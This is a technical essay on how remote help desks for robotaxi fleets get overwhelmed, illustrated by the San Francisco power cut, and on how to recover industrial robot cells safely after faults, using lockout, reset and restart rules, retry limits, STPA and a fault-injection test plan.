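In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, twelve remote staff are on duty and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, so together they can clear 12 × 120 = 1,440 requests an hour.

On a normal day, each car asks for help twice an hour, and the fleet makes 1,000 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, these requests add up to 8.3 hours of work, which keeps about eight staff busy. If the requests come at random, the hourly total will usually vary by only about 3%. With twelve staff, a car waits one or two seconds on average for a free person, so twelve seem like plenty.

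Then the traffic lights fail everywhere, and each car needs an answer after every three minutes of driving. The staff can clear 24 requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, the number of cars equals the rate at which staff clear requests multiplied by the time each car takes to drive, ask and get an answer. If W is the wait in minutes:

500 = 24 × (3 + W), so W = 17.8

Each car drives for three minutes and then stands still for about 18. At any moment, around 72 cars are moving and 428 are blocking junctions. If all the lights fail at once, about 350 cars are standing still after five minutes, so an hour is far too long for a manager to take to notice.

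The calculation exaggerates what happened in San Francisco, where the cars crossed some dark signals without asking and 70 staff served the national fleet. It is more useful for comparing remedies:

| Change | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes |
| Double the staff to 24 | 7 minutes |
| Halve the time per request to 15 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Take 440 of the 500 cars off the road | About half a minute |
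| Let cars cross nine in ten dark signals without asking | About half a minute |

Extra staff help little because answering everyone promptly would keep about 71 people busy, six times as many as are on duty, and they would have to start work within minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo says it can increase remote help as demand rises. That would help on a busy evening, but it is doubtful that any company could multiply its trained staff by six before a queue like this one forms.

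### Planning for a cause that hits every machine

A remote team with enough staff to handle independent faults can still be overwhelmed when one cause affects every machine at once. This risk is easy to miss as a fleet grows. Random requests for help average out more in a larger fleet, so the operator can safely assign more cars to each person on ordinary days, but this leaves fewer staff per car when a shared cause makes many cars need help at once.

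The designer should list the causes that could make many machines need help at once, and estimate the load on remote staff if they all do. For cars, these causes include power cuts, floods, map errors and software updates. In a company with 200 robot cells that pick brackets and one remote help desk, a change to the supplier's bracket coating may cause the cameras in every cell to start misreading the brackets on the same morning. The stopped arms are safe, but technicians facing a long queue may start approving picks without studying the images, as workers do after too many false alarms.

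Waymo's changes after the power cut address the two most effective rows of the table. An alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager says that cars told of an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

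This should prevent a repeat of the same jam, but Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, and a car that skips them relies entirely on its own assessment of the junction. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so a car that crosses dark junctions more decisively has to be better at recognising an officer there. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet partly because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals.

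Marking blackouts also solves only the problem Waymo has already met. Smoke from a wildfire or debris from an earthquake would raise different questions. A more general safeguard is to reduce the number of machines at work as soon as the queue grows, whatever the cause. Zoox, for example, says in its letter that it monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre.

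Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged. The Voice of San Francisco, citing a city hearing in March 2026, attributes the delay to Waymo's protocol of letting passengers finish their trips and to PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. A fixed limit, such as "stop accepting trips when the average wait passes one minute", would not depend on such estimates.

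### When the link fails or nobody answers

A machine should be able to reach a safe state without remote help, because a power cut or an earthquake can disable the network just when many machines need it. Most operators in Markey's inquiry say their vehicles can do this. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance, which may not be possible in the situation that made the vehicle ask for help.

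The designer also has to plan for times when the link works but no remote worker is free to respond. Waymo's letter describes a car that pulls over if it can't maintain a stable connection. But by the company's account, the cars at dark signals could reach the remote centre and had to wait, so a check for lost contact would not have helped them. Aurora's rule covers both cases, because its truck makes a safe manoeuvre if a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason".

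Every request to remote staff needs a time limit and a planned response for when it runs out, as in a handover on the spot. At a dark junction, a car might wait 30 seconds before the stop line and then pull in to the kerb or turn onto a quieter street. It should ask for help before entering the junction. Pausing in a live lane arguably falls short of Smith's standard for a minimal risk condition if a human driver would not pause there.

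In remote driving, the time limit for a gap in commands has to be a fraction of a second, because nobody is steering once the commands stop. When the limit passes, the car should brake to a halt and refuse further commands until the remote driver has confirmed that they have a current view of the scene.

A network outage also affects every machine in the area at once. If hundreds of cars respond by pulling over, they may run out of places to do so, and later cars will stop in traffic. The operator can reduce the problem by using more than one mobile network and by letting a car that is driving normally finish its trip or return to its depot.

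### Police, firefighters and other outsiders

Emergency crews sometimes need to take control of a company's machine. They may have to stop it, move it or keep it out of a street, and they can't wait for one of the company's remote agents to become free.

During the power cut in San Francisco, the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of its staff spent 53 minutes on hold. At the hearing, a city supervisor compared this wait with the 30 seconds that state law requires. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. With a separate hotline team, first responders would not have shared staff with the cars.

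Even a well-staffed hotline depends on the telephone network, so crews also need a way to move the machine themselves. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had disengaged and moved by hand that day. City officials objected to becoming a roadside assistance service, and Waymo agreed that the city relied too much on its crews to move cars. The company should collect its own cars, but a firefighter facing a blocked street still needs a way to move one within seconds. A warehouse robot stopped in front of a fire exit should likewise have a marked brake release that lets one person push it aside without a password.

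Remote staff who respond only to requests won't see a problem that the car has not recognised, so they offer little protection against mistakes such as missing a police instruction. Police officers usually give these instructions by gesture or by how they drive. In a traffic break, for example, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that tried to drive past one in November 2026.

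### The freeway restriction and the new rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, partly because of that incident but mainly because of problems in construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame the week before the restriction became public. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

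Waymo had already paused freeway driving in May after similar incidents, and had begun to resume it by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The DMV based its case partly on the problem's return after corrective action. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets too.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo has since issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that the recall filing contained no final remedy for them. Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before the DMV lifts the restriction.

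Texas will also require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of robotaxi fleets after vehicles blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency response plan would address the San Francisco failure only if it covered an overloaded remote centre as well as a single stranded car. An assessor could ask the operator to simulate a citywide power cut and measure how long the last car in the queue waits for help.

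Markey's office has announced a federal bill covering where remote staff may work, their qualifications, transmission delay and reporting. Limits on transmission delay alone would not have prevented the December jams. Requiring reports of the longest waits for an answer and the number of machines per person on duty would give regulators better warning of the next jam.

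## Recovering from a fault and restarting

Once someone has taken control of a stopped machine, they still have to get it working again. Recovery has three stages: removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions the task needs, and resuming the task. People can easily mistake the end of the first stage for full recovery, because the arm has stopped moving and nobody is hurt.

Suppose the tray in the bracket cell has a slot for each bracket. The arm is pushing a bracket into its slot when the bracket catches on the edge, and the arm stops with the bracket half inserted.

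| Stage | Complete when | With the bracket half inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the danger | The arm is at rest and is not touching or threatening anyone | Succeeds: the arm stops and its brakes hold |
| Restore the conditions | The arm, bracket and tray are ready for the next step, and the program's records match them | Fails: the bracket is crooked, and the program may record the slot as full |
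| Resume the task | The arm has started again and completed the step that failed | Fails: the arm bends the bracket or drags the tray |

A protective stop keeps the program's place, so an arm that continues from there will push harder on the crooked bracket. If the program starts from the beginning, the arm swings back towards the bin with the bracket still wedged in the tray. Resuming can also fail after the other stages have succeeded. If the tray has shifted by 3 mm, the next bracket can catch in the same place even after the worker has removed the first one, corrected the records and restarted the arm.

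Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failure can leave a robot in a state where it cannot continue its original plan. Kim and colleagues include such unrecoverable states in their definition of safety, alongside injury and damage. This makes sense for a robot near people, because someone then has to reach in and fix the problem.

### The RECOLL project

RECOLL, a demonstration project on manufacturing robots, studied what happens when people do something that the designers of a cell did not plan for. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, in *Handling change during operation*, explain that the system tracked chosen points of interest while the robot worked and looked for departures from the expected task. When it found one, the robot went into an error state and suspended all movement. There were two kinds of error state:

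- **Confirm and continue.** The problem does not affect later tasks. The robot waits for the operator to confirm that they have dealt with it, then carries on.
- **Full reset.** The problem prevents the robot, the operator or both from doing any further step. Someone has to reset the whole cell and restart the cycle.

In the bracket cell, a worker who drops a seal in front of the gripper could pick it up and confirm. A half-inserted bracket that has pulled the tray out of position might require a full reset.

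Fogliazza and colleagues observed the most dangerous situations during and after emergency stops. Conservative safety rules triggered these stops, mostly after harmless interactions or when people entered the shared workspace. Full resets seemed the more dangerous of the two error states, because the robot could stop while holding a load over a place where someone might be. Most unexpected dangers arose while the robot was working by itself, so the researchers concluded that limiting access was probably the most important precaution.

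They do not say how many people, trials or stops there were. They say that their equipment could measure how likely the unplanned hazards were, but they do not report the results. "Most dangerous" is therefore their judgement, not a count of injuries. They add that the safety rules were strict enough to keep the hazards from harming anyone.

This evidence justifies treating the time after a stop as a separate phase of work with its own hazards. It also gives designers a safety reason to reduce nuisance stops, which lead people to enter the cell when they would otherwise have stayed out. It doesn't show that fewer people are injured in cells with fewer stops, since a cell may also stop less often because it fails to detect real dangers.

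### Accidents during troubleshooting and maintenance

Injury records show that people die while fixing robots' problems, although the records cannot test RECOLL's finding directly. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 robot-related deaths in a national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.

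Maintenance appears in the records of 24 of the 41 deaths. Only 17 of those records include a description of the work, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. At least 29% of all the deaths therefore happened during this kind of work, and the share could well be higher. Maintenance appears in 42% of the records up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but better reporting may explain some of the rise, because the records had room for more detail from 2011.

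Layne's data do not include the hours people spent on each kind of work, which a designer would need to compare the risks. If troubleshooting and clearing took up 5% of workers' time near robots and accounted for 29% of deaths, an hour of this work would be about eight times as deadly as an hour of other work near robots. The 5% is illustrative, but the share is probably small in a cell that runs well.

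Less severe injuries are more common but harder to link to fault recovery. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. The robot had power in 48.5% of them and no power in 18.8%, and the researchers could not tell in the rest. Cutting the power would not have prevented the injuries that happened when it was already off. Overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, caused about a fifth of the claims, and slips, trips and falls caused about a tenth. A recovery plan therefore has to cover lifting and access as well as unexpected motion.

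*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 severe US accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The study recommends safeguards that can detect individual hands and fingers, which matters when a worker reaches around a gripper to free a part.

### The death of Regina Elsea

On 18 June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama. She and three co-workers were trying to clear a sensor fault when a robot restarted and crushed her.

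Nobody in the cell had followed lockout, the procedure for cutting off a machine's energy and preventing anyone from restoring it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times in the previous 15 minutes. Supervisors were present and did nothing, and on two other occasions went in without lockout themselves. Ajin had written procedures but knew that its supervisors had not enforced them effectively for at least two years.

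Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) reports that a judge later upheld most of the regulator's 51 citations. An OSHA official said the company had taken shortcuts to minimise downtime.

Enforcement was the most obvious failure, but the number of entries in those 15 minutes also suggests a design problem. If lockout takes four minutes and a cell needs ten entries a shift, following the rule takes 40 minutes, and lockout looks less necessary each time someone skips it without harm. A designer can reduce entries by putting sensors where people can clean them from outside. In archived safety recommendations, the US health agency CDC also advises remote diagnostics, so that people can do as much troubleshooting as possible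 from outside the robot's area.

### Isolating power and releasing stored energy

An emergency stop does not isolate a robot, because someone else can reset the stop. To lock out the robot, a worker shuts it down, turns off its supply at an isolating switch and padlocks the switch. The worker then releases any stored energy and tries to start the robot to confirm that it cannot move. Each person who goes in fits their own lock and keeps the key, so the power stays off until the last person has come out.

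Stored energy can move parts of a robot after the power is off. OSHA lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the sources. It gives 80 to 90 psi as the typical air pressure for grippers. At 87 psi (6 bar), a piston 4 cm across pushes with about 750 newtons.

| Source of energy | What it can do | How to make it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Raised arm | Fall when someone releases a brake | Lower it or prop it up |
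| Compressed air | Move the gripper's fingers | Block the fingers, then let the air out |
| Spring that closes the gripper | Snap the fingers shut when the bracket comes out | Block the fingers before removing the bracket |
| Capacitors in the motor drives | Give an electric shock | Wait as long as the maker specifies, then measure the voltage |
| Bracket wedged under strain | Spring out | Ease the arm back before cutting the power |

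The order of these steps matters. If air pressure holds the gripper open against its spring, letting the air out closes the gripper on any hand inside. A worker who cuts the power before easing the arm back loses the simplest way to relieve the strain on the bracket.

Some faults appear only while the power is on. If someone has to work on one inside the safeguarded space, OSHA recommends putting the robot in manual mode and warns that some of the usual safeguards may be inactive. In the bracket cell, the worker can back the arm off with the pendant, relying on its enabling switch and speed limit for protection. Repairing the gripper or reaching into its mechanism requires lockout.

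### Freeing a trapped person

Lockout can get in the way of a rescue, since it removes the power that could lift the arm. In the bracket cell, a trained colleague uses the manual brake release instead, in these steps:

1. Press the emergency stop and call for help. Do not reset the cell, because the arm might continue in the direction that trapped the person.
2. Support the arm before releasing any brake.
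3. Release one joint's brake at a time, and move the arm back the way it came.
4. Once the person is free, lock out the power and leave the cell as it is for investigators.

The designer should calculate how much weight a rescuer has to support. If the moving part of the arm has a mass of 15 kg and its centre of mass is halfway between the shoulder and the gripper, someone holding the gripper supports about 7.5 kg when the arm is horizontal, which one person can manage. On an industrial arm with 200 kg of moving parts, the load would be 100 kg, so the rescuers would need a hoist or props.

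Somebody also has to notice the accident. Layne describes the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, where the robot kept working and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. If people work alone at the bracket cell, an unexplained force at the tray should set off an alarm that someone elsewhere can hear.

### The recovery procedure

The half-inserted bracket shows how a worker would recover the cell after an ordinary fault:

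1. **Secure.** The worker checks that the arm is at rest and not pressing on anyone, and keeps others away. Anyone who has to reach into the mechanism locks out the power first.
2. **Diagnose.** The worker looks at the display for the reason for the stop, the force on the gripper and the last camera image. The bracket may be bent, the tray may have moved, or the bracket may have slipped in the gripper.
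3. **Choose a restart point.** The worker decides which step the arm should do next, given the actual condition of the bracket and tray.
4. **Check it.** The robot takes a new image and compares its records with the cell. The worker then leaves the arm's reach and has it make its first movement slowly.
5. **Reset.** The worker confirms that the cause is gone and nobody is in the danger area. The safety controller checks its own circuits and clears the stop.
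6. **Restart.** The worker gives a separate command, and the arm begins to move.

Gao and colleagues make a similar point about diagnosis, using the example of a missed grasp. The miss might result from an old position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late movement. If the record contains only "grasp failed", the worker cannot tell from it which of these to correct.

The choice of restart point depends on how much has changed since the stop:

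| Restart point | When it is suitable | Example in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the movement | Nothing has moved and nothing is in the way | A hand has briefly broken the light curtain |
| Repeat the step | The part is undamaged and the arm can return to the start of the step | The worker frees the bracket and the arm lifts it clear of the slot |
| Start the next cycle | The part is lost but everything else is in order | The worker discards a bent bracket and marks the slot as empty |
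| Reset the whole cell | Nobody can tell which records are still correct | The tray has moved and several brackets are loose |

RECOLL found full resets to be the most dangerous and disruptive, so the designer should make the earlier restart points possible wherever it is safe. For example, a sensor in each slot would let the robot correct its records after a worker removes a bracket.

Checking a repair can be as dangerous as making it. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, from a register of robot accidents, describes a 63-year-old worker who adjusted a sensor in March 2018 and asked the operator to restart three robots to test the adjustment. The worker watched two complete cycles, then entered one robot's area during the third and was killed. Anyone who wants to go in for another look during such a check has to stop the cell again first, even if the previous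 cycles went well.

### Why reset and restart are separate

Reset re-arms the safeguards, while restart begins motion. If one button did both, a worker who meant only to acknowledge an alarm could set the robot moving. Separating the two steps also gives the worker a moment to look round the cell and warn others.

ISO 13849-1 requires a manual reset to be a deliberate action that does not itself start the machine. The reset button must be outside the danger area, with a good view of it. The safety controller should respond only when the worker releases the button, so that a jammed or taped-down button cannot clear every later stop. Under the EU machinery regulation, releasing an emergency stop button may likewise permit a restart but must not cause one.

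The law and the standards restrict automatic restart because a clear sensor signal does not prove that the danger area is empty. In one of OSHA's examples, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signaled that the robot could resume, and the robot struck the worker. A person can also be inside the danger area when its gate is closed. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker troubleshooting a laser in 2019 entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robot arm then struck them.

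For the bracket cell, the rules are:

| Cause of the stop | Reset | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Hand through the light curtain | Automatic when the hand leaves | Automatic |
| Emergency stop | Someone releases the red button, then presses reset | Separate start command |
| Power failure | Worker, after checking the cell | Separate start command |
| Jam that the robot could not clear | Worker, after clearing it | Separate start command |
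| Fault in the safety controller or light curtain | Technician, after repairing and testing it | Separate start command |

The light curtain is the only exception, and the employer has to reconsider it if anyone moves the tray, because a person might then fit in the gap. The power-failure rule follows OSHA's point that turning on the power should not by itself make a robot move.

### Returning to the last known safe state

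Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, built a supervisor, a program that coordinates the robot's work and its changes of control, around a Universal Robots arm. The arm tightens a bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes, a job that people would rather do remotely in places such as nuclear facilities. The supervisor divides it into six steps:

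1. **Approach.** The arm moves near the bolt.
2. **Identify.** A vision system finds the centre of the bolt.
3. **Couple.** The arm fits its socket over the bolt.
4. **Tighten.** The driver turns the bolt until it reaches the required torque.
5. **Release.** The driver turns back slightly so the socket can come off.
6. **Withdraw.** The arm moves away to a safe position.

After each step, the operator checks the result and either approves the next step or repeats the last one. If the operator or the system detects a fault, the supervisor returns the arm to its last known safe state. The operator can then repeat the step in automatic mode or switch to manual mode and steer the arm with a handheld device that transmits the forces on the tool. The two modes never share control within a step.

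Pagliara and colleagues tested three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Socket out of line with the bolt | 20 attempts with an arm that yields to contact and 20 with a rigid one | Average peak force of 50 newtons with the yielding arm and 163 with the rigid one; no safety stops with the yielding arm, but one in every attempt with the rigid one |
| Bolt position wrong by about 4 cm | The operator notices during coupling and takes over | The operator completes the coupling by hand |
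| Bolt driver broken | 20 attempts to tighten the bolt manually | 19 successes; 3 to 10 seconds to take manual control |

The comparison between the yielding and rigid arms is the most useful result for a designer who wants fewer recoveries. A small change in how the arm responds to contact prevented all of those stops, each of which would have needed a manual reset.

The 95% success rate for manual tightening is less certain. It comes from only 20 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. One experienced operator made all the attempts, so they are weak evidence of how well a worker who uses the controls twice a year would do. In the single failure, the arm collided with itself without the operator realising, although the display showed its full posture.

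The researchers also emulated the vision system and planned the faults in advance, so the tests show that a prepared operator can recover from these faults, but not how often they would occur or how quickly someone would notice them. A study they cite of similar work at the JET fusion facility gives a better idea of the delays. Unplanned actions there took about 30% of the working time, and individual delays ranged from 12 seconds to more than ten minutes.

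Returning the arm to a safe position does not undo what it has done. After the arm withdraws, a bolt may still be half tightened or a bracket bent. Pagliara and colleagues acknowledge that their checks of torque and appearance could pass a joint that would fail a leak test. The saved state should therefore include the condition of the workpiece as well as the position of the arm.

The robot's path back to its last safe state also has to be clear. In the bracket cell, the last safe state before placing a bracket might be "arm 10 cm above the tray, bracket in the gripper, slot empty". That record stops being reliable as soon as someone reaches in, so before retreating, the robot needs the same checks as when a worker hands back control.

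### Learned recovery and human corrections

A learned controller may handle a normal pick well but have little idea what to do with a crooked bracket, because the recordings it trained on contain mostly successful picks. Engineers can address this by training it on human corrections:

1. The robot works under supervision until it starts to make a mistake.
2. A person takes over, moves the arm back to a good position and completes the pick.
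3. Engineers add the correction to the training data, but leave out the robot's mistaken movements so that it does not learn to repeat them.
4. They retrain the controller and collect more corrections, since the new version will make different mistakes.

A person who corrects a robot's mistake has to do it in a way the robot can safely copy. If workers free wedged brackets by tugging them, the controller may learn to tug too, even when a finger is in the way. Limits on force and speed should therefore apply during recovery as they do in normal work.

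One overall success rate is not enough to judge the result. Suppose the bracket cell makes 1,000 picks before and after this training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful first attempts | 950 | 960 |
| Failures the robot recovers from | 10 of 50 | 28 of 40 |
| Picks that need a worker | 40 | 12 |
| Overall success without help | 96.0% | 98.8% |

In this invented example, the robot makes only slightly fewer mistakes, but calls to the worker fall by 70%. The benefit would be much smaller if some of the 28 recoveries scratched a bracket or pushed the tray out of line. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that completion rates can count successes that involved unsafe behaviour together with safe ones, and recommends reporting the two separately, along with how often people had to intervene.

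Detecting a failure is much easier than recovering from it. Pagliara and colleagues compare their supervisor with an automatic fastening system whose failure detector made no errors in tests on ten real industrial parts. That system could recognise five kinds of failure, but it retried by itself after only one of them, a timeout, and called a person for the other four. They know of no published fastening system that both detects and recovers from the alignment and contact faults they studied. The comparison favours their own design, which relies on an operator, but it is a good reason to ask for separate detection and recovery results.

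A retrained controller may also lose abilities that the old one had. Before installing it, engineers should test it on the faults that earlier versions could handle, and they should keep the old version available. A cell that retrained its controller automatically every night would run an unchecked controller the next morning.

### Setting a limit on retries

A robot that can recover by itself needs a rule for when to stop trying. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting repeated attempts because contact, wear, delay and the burden on people add up. Each failed attempt is also evidence that the cause will not go away by itself.

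Suppose 90% of missed picks in the bracket cell have a temporary cause, such as a bracket lying at an awkward angle, and a retry then works 80% of the time. The other 10% have a lasting cause, such as a bracket caught under the edge of the bin, and a retry never works. After k failed retries, the probability that the cause is temporary is:

q = (0.9 × 0.2ᵏ) / (0.9 × 0.2ᵏ + 0.1)

The next retry works with probability 0.8q. If it works, it saves the worker a one-minute visit. Every retry takes 5 seconds, and if the cause is lasting, the retry has a 10% chance of making the jam worse and adding another ten minutes of delay. The average time saved is therefore 60 × 0.8q seconds, and the average time lost is 5 + 60 × (1 − q) seconds.

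| Failed retries so far | Chance that the cause is temporary | Chance that the next retry works | Average saving | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 72% | 43 s | 11 s |
| 1 | 64% | 51% | 31 s | 26 s |
| 2 | 26% | 21% | 13 s | 49 s |

Only the first two retries are worthwhile, so the limit should be two. The robot therefore calls someone after three misses, counting the original attempt.

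The retry limit depends on how long help takes to arrive. If a visit takes five minutes, a third retry is also worthwhile. Engineers should estimate these figures from the cell's own records and recalculate the limit when the brackets or the gripper change. The calculation applies only when a retry cannot hurt anyone. If the arm may have touched a person, the limit is zero, however long the worker takes to arrive.

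A retry should also differ from the failed attempt, because repeating the same movement with the same information is likely to produce the same miss. The robot can take a new image, approach from another angle or choose a different bracket.

The cell needs a second limit for problems that never use up the retries on a single pick. If the camera is slightly out of line, the gripper might miss every bracket once and then succeed, while the extra contact gradually damages the parts. At 125 picks an hour and a 1% fault rate, the cell should average 1.25 faulty picks an hour. If the faults are independent, six or more in one hour would happen by chance only about once every five weeks of 16-hour days. Six is therefore a reasonable point to stop and call someone, even if every retry has worked. Pressing reset should not clear this count, or a worker in a hurry could keep the cell running without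 anyone looking for the cause.

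## Testing the design and judging the evidence

An assessor who watches the bracket cell for an hour will probably see it work, but will learn little about how it responds to a welded contactor, a trapped hand or a worker who resets alarms without looking. The designer therefore has to state what the cell will do when something fails and give the assessor reasons to believe it.

### The safety case

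A safety case consists of a claim about a system, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. For the bracket cell, the main claim is that every fault leads to a safe state that people can recover from.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer has identified the faults that matter | Hazard analysis and records from similar cells | A test that turns up a fault missing from the list |
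| The cell responds before the fault can hurt anyone | Self-tests and measured stopping times | A response time above 0.16 s near the tray |
| The response leads to the right safe state for the phase | Deliberate faults in every phase | An arm that stops and drops its bracket |
| The safe state lasts until someone comes | A night with the power off | An arm that sags onto the tray |
| People can free a trapped person, clear the fault and restart | Timed trials with the cell's own workers | A restart while someone is within the arm's reach |
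| All of this holds when one cause affects many cells | A simulated mass failure | Technicians who approve picks without opening the image |

The word "every" is the weakest part of the main claim because no list of faults is complete. The argument therefore needs a part that doesn't depend on the list. The light curtain and the limits on speed and force respond to what the arm does, whatever the cause, so they also protect against unforeseen faults in the vision computer. They don't protect against unforeseen faults in the safety chain itself, which is a good reason to keep the chain simple enough to analyse completely.

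The evidence must also cover the assembled cell because, as Gao and colleagues point out, tests of a learned controller or its guardrails cover only components.

### Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

A list of broken parts will miss accidents in which every part works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for these by examining commands instead of components. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps:

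1. **Define the purpose.** List the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. Seven to ten hazards are usually enough, and none should name a component.
2. **Model the control structure.** Draw who or what commands each part of the system, and what feedback comes back.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** Ask when each command would be dangerous if the controller gave it, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or too short a time.
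4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Work out why a controller might act unsafely, or why the system might not carry out a safe command.

The 2 cm lift at the tray is a good command to analyse because it is the only movement the arm may make after a fault. The loss to prevent is an injury to the worker. The hazards are that the arm keeps pressing on a person (H1) and that it pulls or strikes a person (H2). In the control structure, the safety controller receives force and position readings and commands the motors and brakes. People can intervene with the emergency stop and the manual brake release.

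| How the lift becomes unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The safety controller does not command the lift while the gripper is pressing on a hand (H1) |
| Given | The safety controller commands the lift while a finger is hooked through the bracket (H2) |
| Wrong time or order | The safety controller commands the lift after it has already applied the brakes (H1) |
| Wrong duration | The safety controller ends the lift after 1 mm, while the hand is still trapped (H1) |

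Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because nobody would include a command in the design if it were always dangerous.

In step four, the analyst asks why the arm might fail to lift off a trapped hand. Someone may have fitted a heavier gripper without updating the settings, or set the force sensor to zero while the arm was already pressing on something. Less obviously, a colleague who sees the trapped hand may press the emergency stop, which cuts the power before the arm can lift. The hand then stays trapped even though both protective measures worked as designed. The designer could let the lift finish before the power goes off, if the assessor accepts this as part of a controlled stop. Otherwise, the brake release is the only way to free the hand after an emergency stop, and everyone near the cell has to know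 how to use it.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays, when radiation prevents staff from doing so. They combined STPA with a method for checking whether each of the robot's actions could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Many of the hazards they found came from poor timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than failed components. Such problems may be common, but this was a paper analysis of a prototype, so it shows which hazards analysts can foresee, not how often they occur.

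In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Lesage applied STPA to a robot that takes parts from a worker. The unsafe actions included grabbing a part before the worker had let go and releasing one before it was secure. Lesage found the method well suited to such robots but warned that it has no test for completeness and that reviewing every combination produces an unmanageable number of entries. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write the scenarios, partly to make gaps visible.

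An assessor can estimate roughly how many unsafe actions have been missed by having two teams analyse the same design separately. Suppose one finds 20 unsafe actions, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have found 23, and the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. The true total is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The assessor can also compare the teams' lists with the list of unsafe handover actions from Mascherona and colleagues.

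### A fault-injection plan

In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose and record how the system responds. The plan below builds on one by Ding and colleagues, who planned 20 to 30 trials each of intrusions, emergency stops and lost communication for their humanoid cell. It adds tests of people and of faults that share a cause. Testers should use a rod or a foam hand in place of a person wherever the arm could hit someone.

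| Test | How to cause it | What to measure | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion in each automatic phase | Push a rod through the curtain at random moments, and at top speed with the heaviest bracket | Response time, stopping distance, grip on the bracket, the step at which work resumes | The arm takes longer than its time budget or drops the bracket |
| Intrusion while clearing a jam | The curtain is off, so release the pendant's enabling switch, then squeeze it hard | Stopping time and distance | The arm keeps moving |
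| Emergency stop in every phase | Press the button, including during the 2 cm lift | The same, plus whether a trapped foam hand comes free | Releasing the button starts the arm, or nobody can free the hand |
| Loss of communication | Unplug the vision computer, the pendant and the factory network in turn; then resend an old image with a new time stamp | Time to the safe state, and what happens when the link returns | The arm restarts by itself or acts on the old image |
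| Repeated reset | Press reset 20 times with a bracket still wedged, then tape the button down | Movements, log entries and the count of recent faults | The arm moves or the count returns to zero |
| Absent worker | Cause a jam and leave the cell alone overnight | Time until the supervisor gets a call, and any movement of the arm | The call never arrives or the arm sags |
| Distracted worker | Cause a jam without warning while the worker is fitting seals | Time to take control, direction of the first movement, whether the worker looks before resetting | Safety depends on a quick or correct response |
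| One cause, many cells | Send images of a new bracket coating to ten cells at once, then cut the power to the hall | Longest wait for help, picks approved unseen, blocked exits | The last cell in the queue cannot wait safely |

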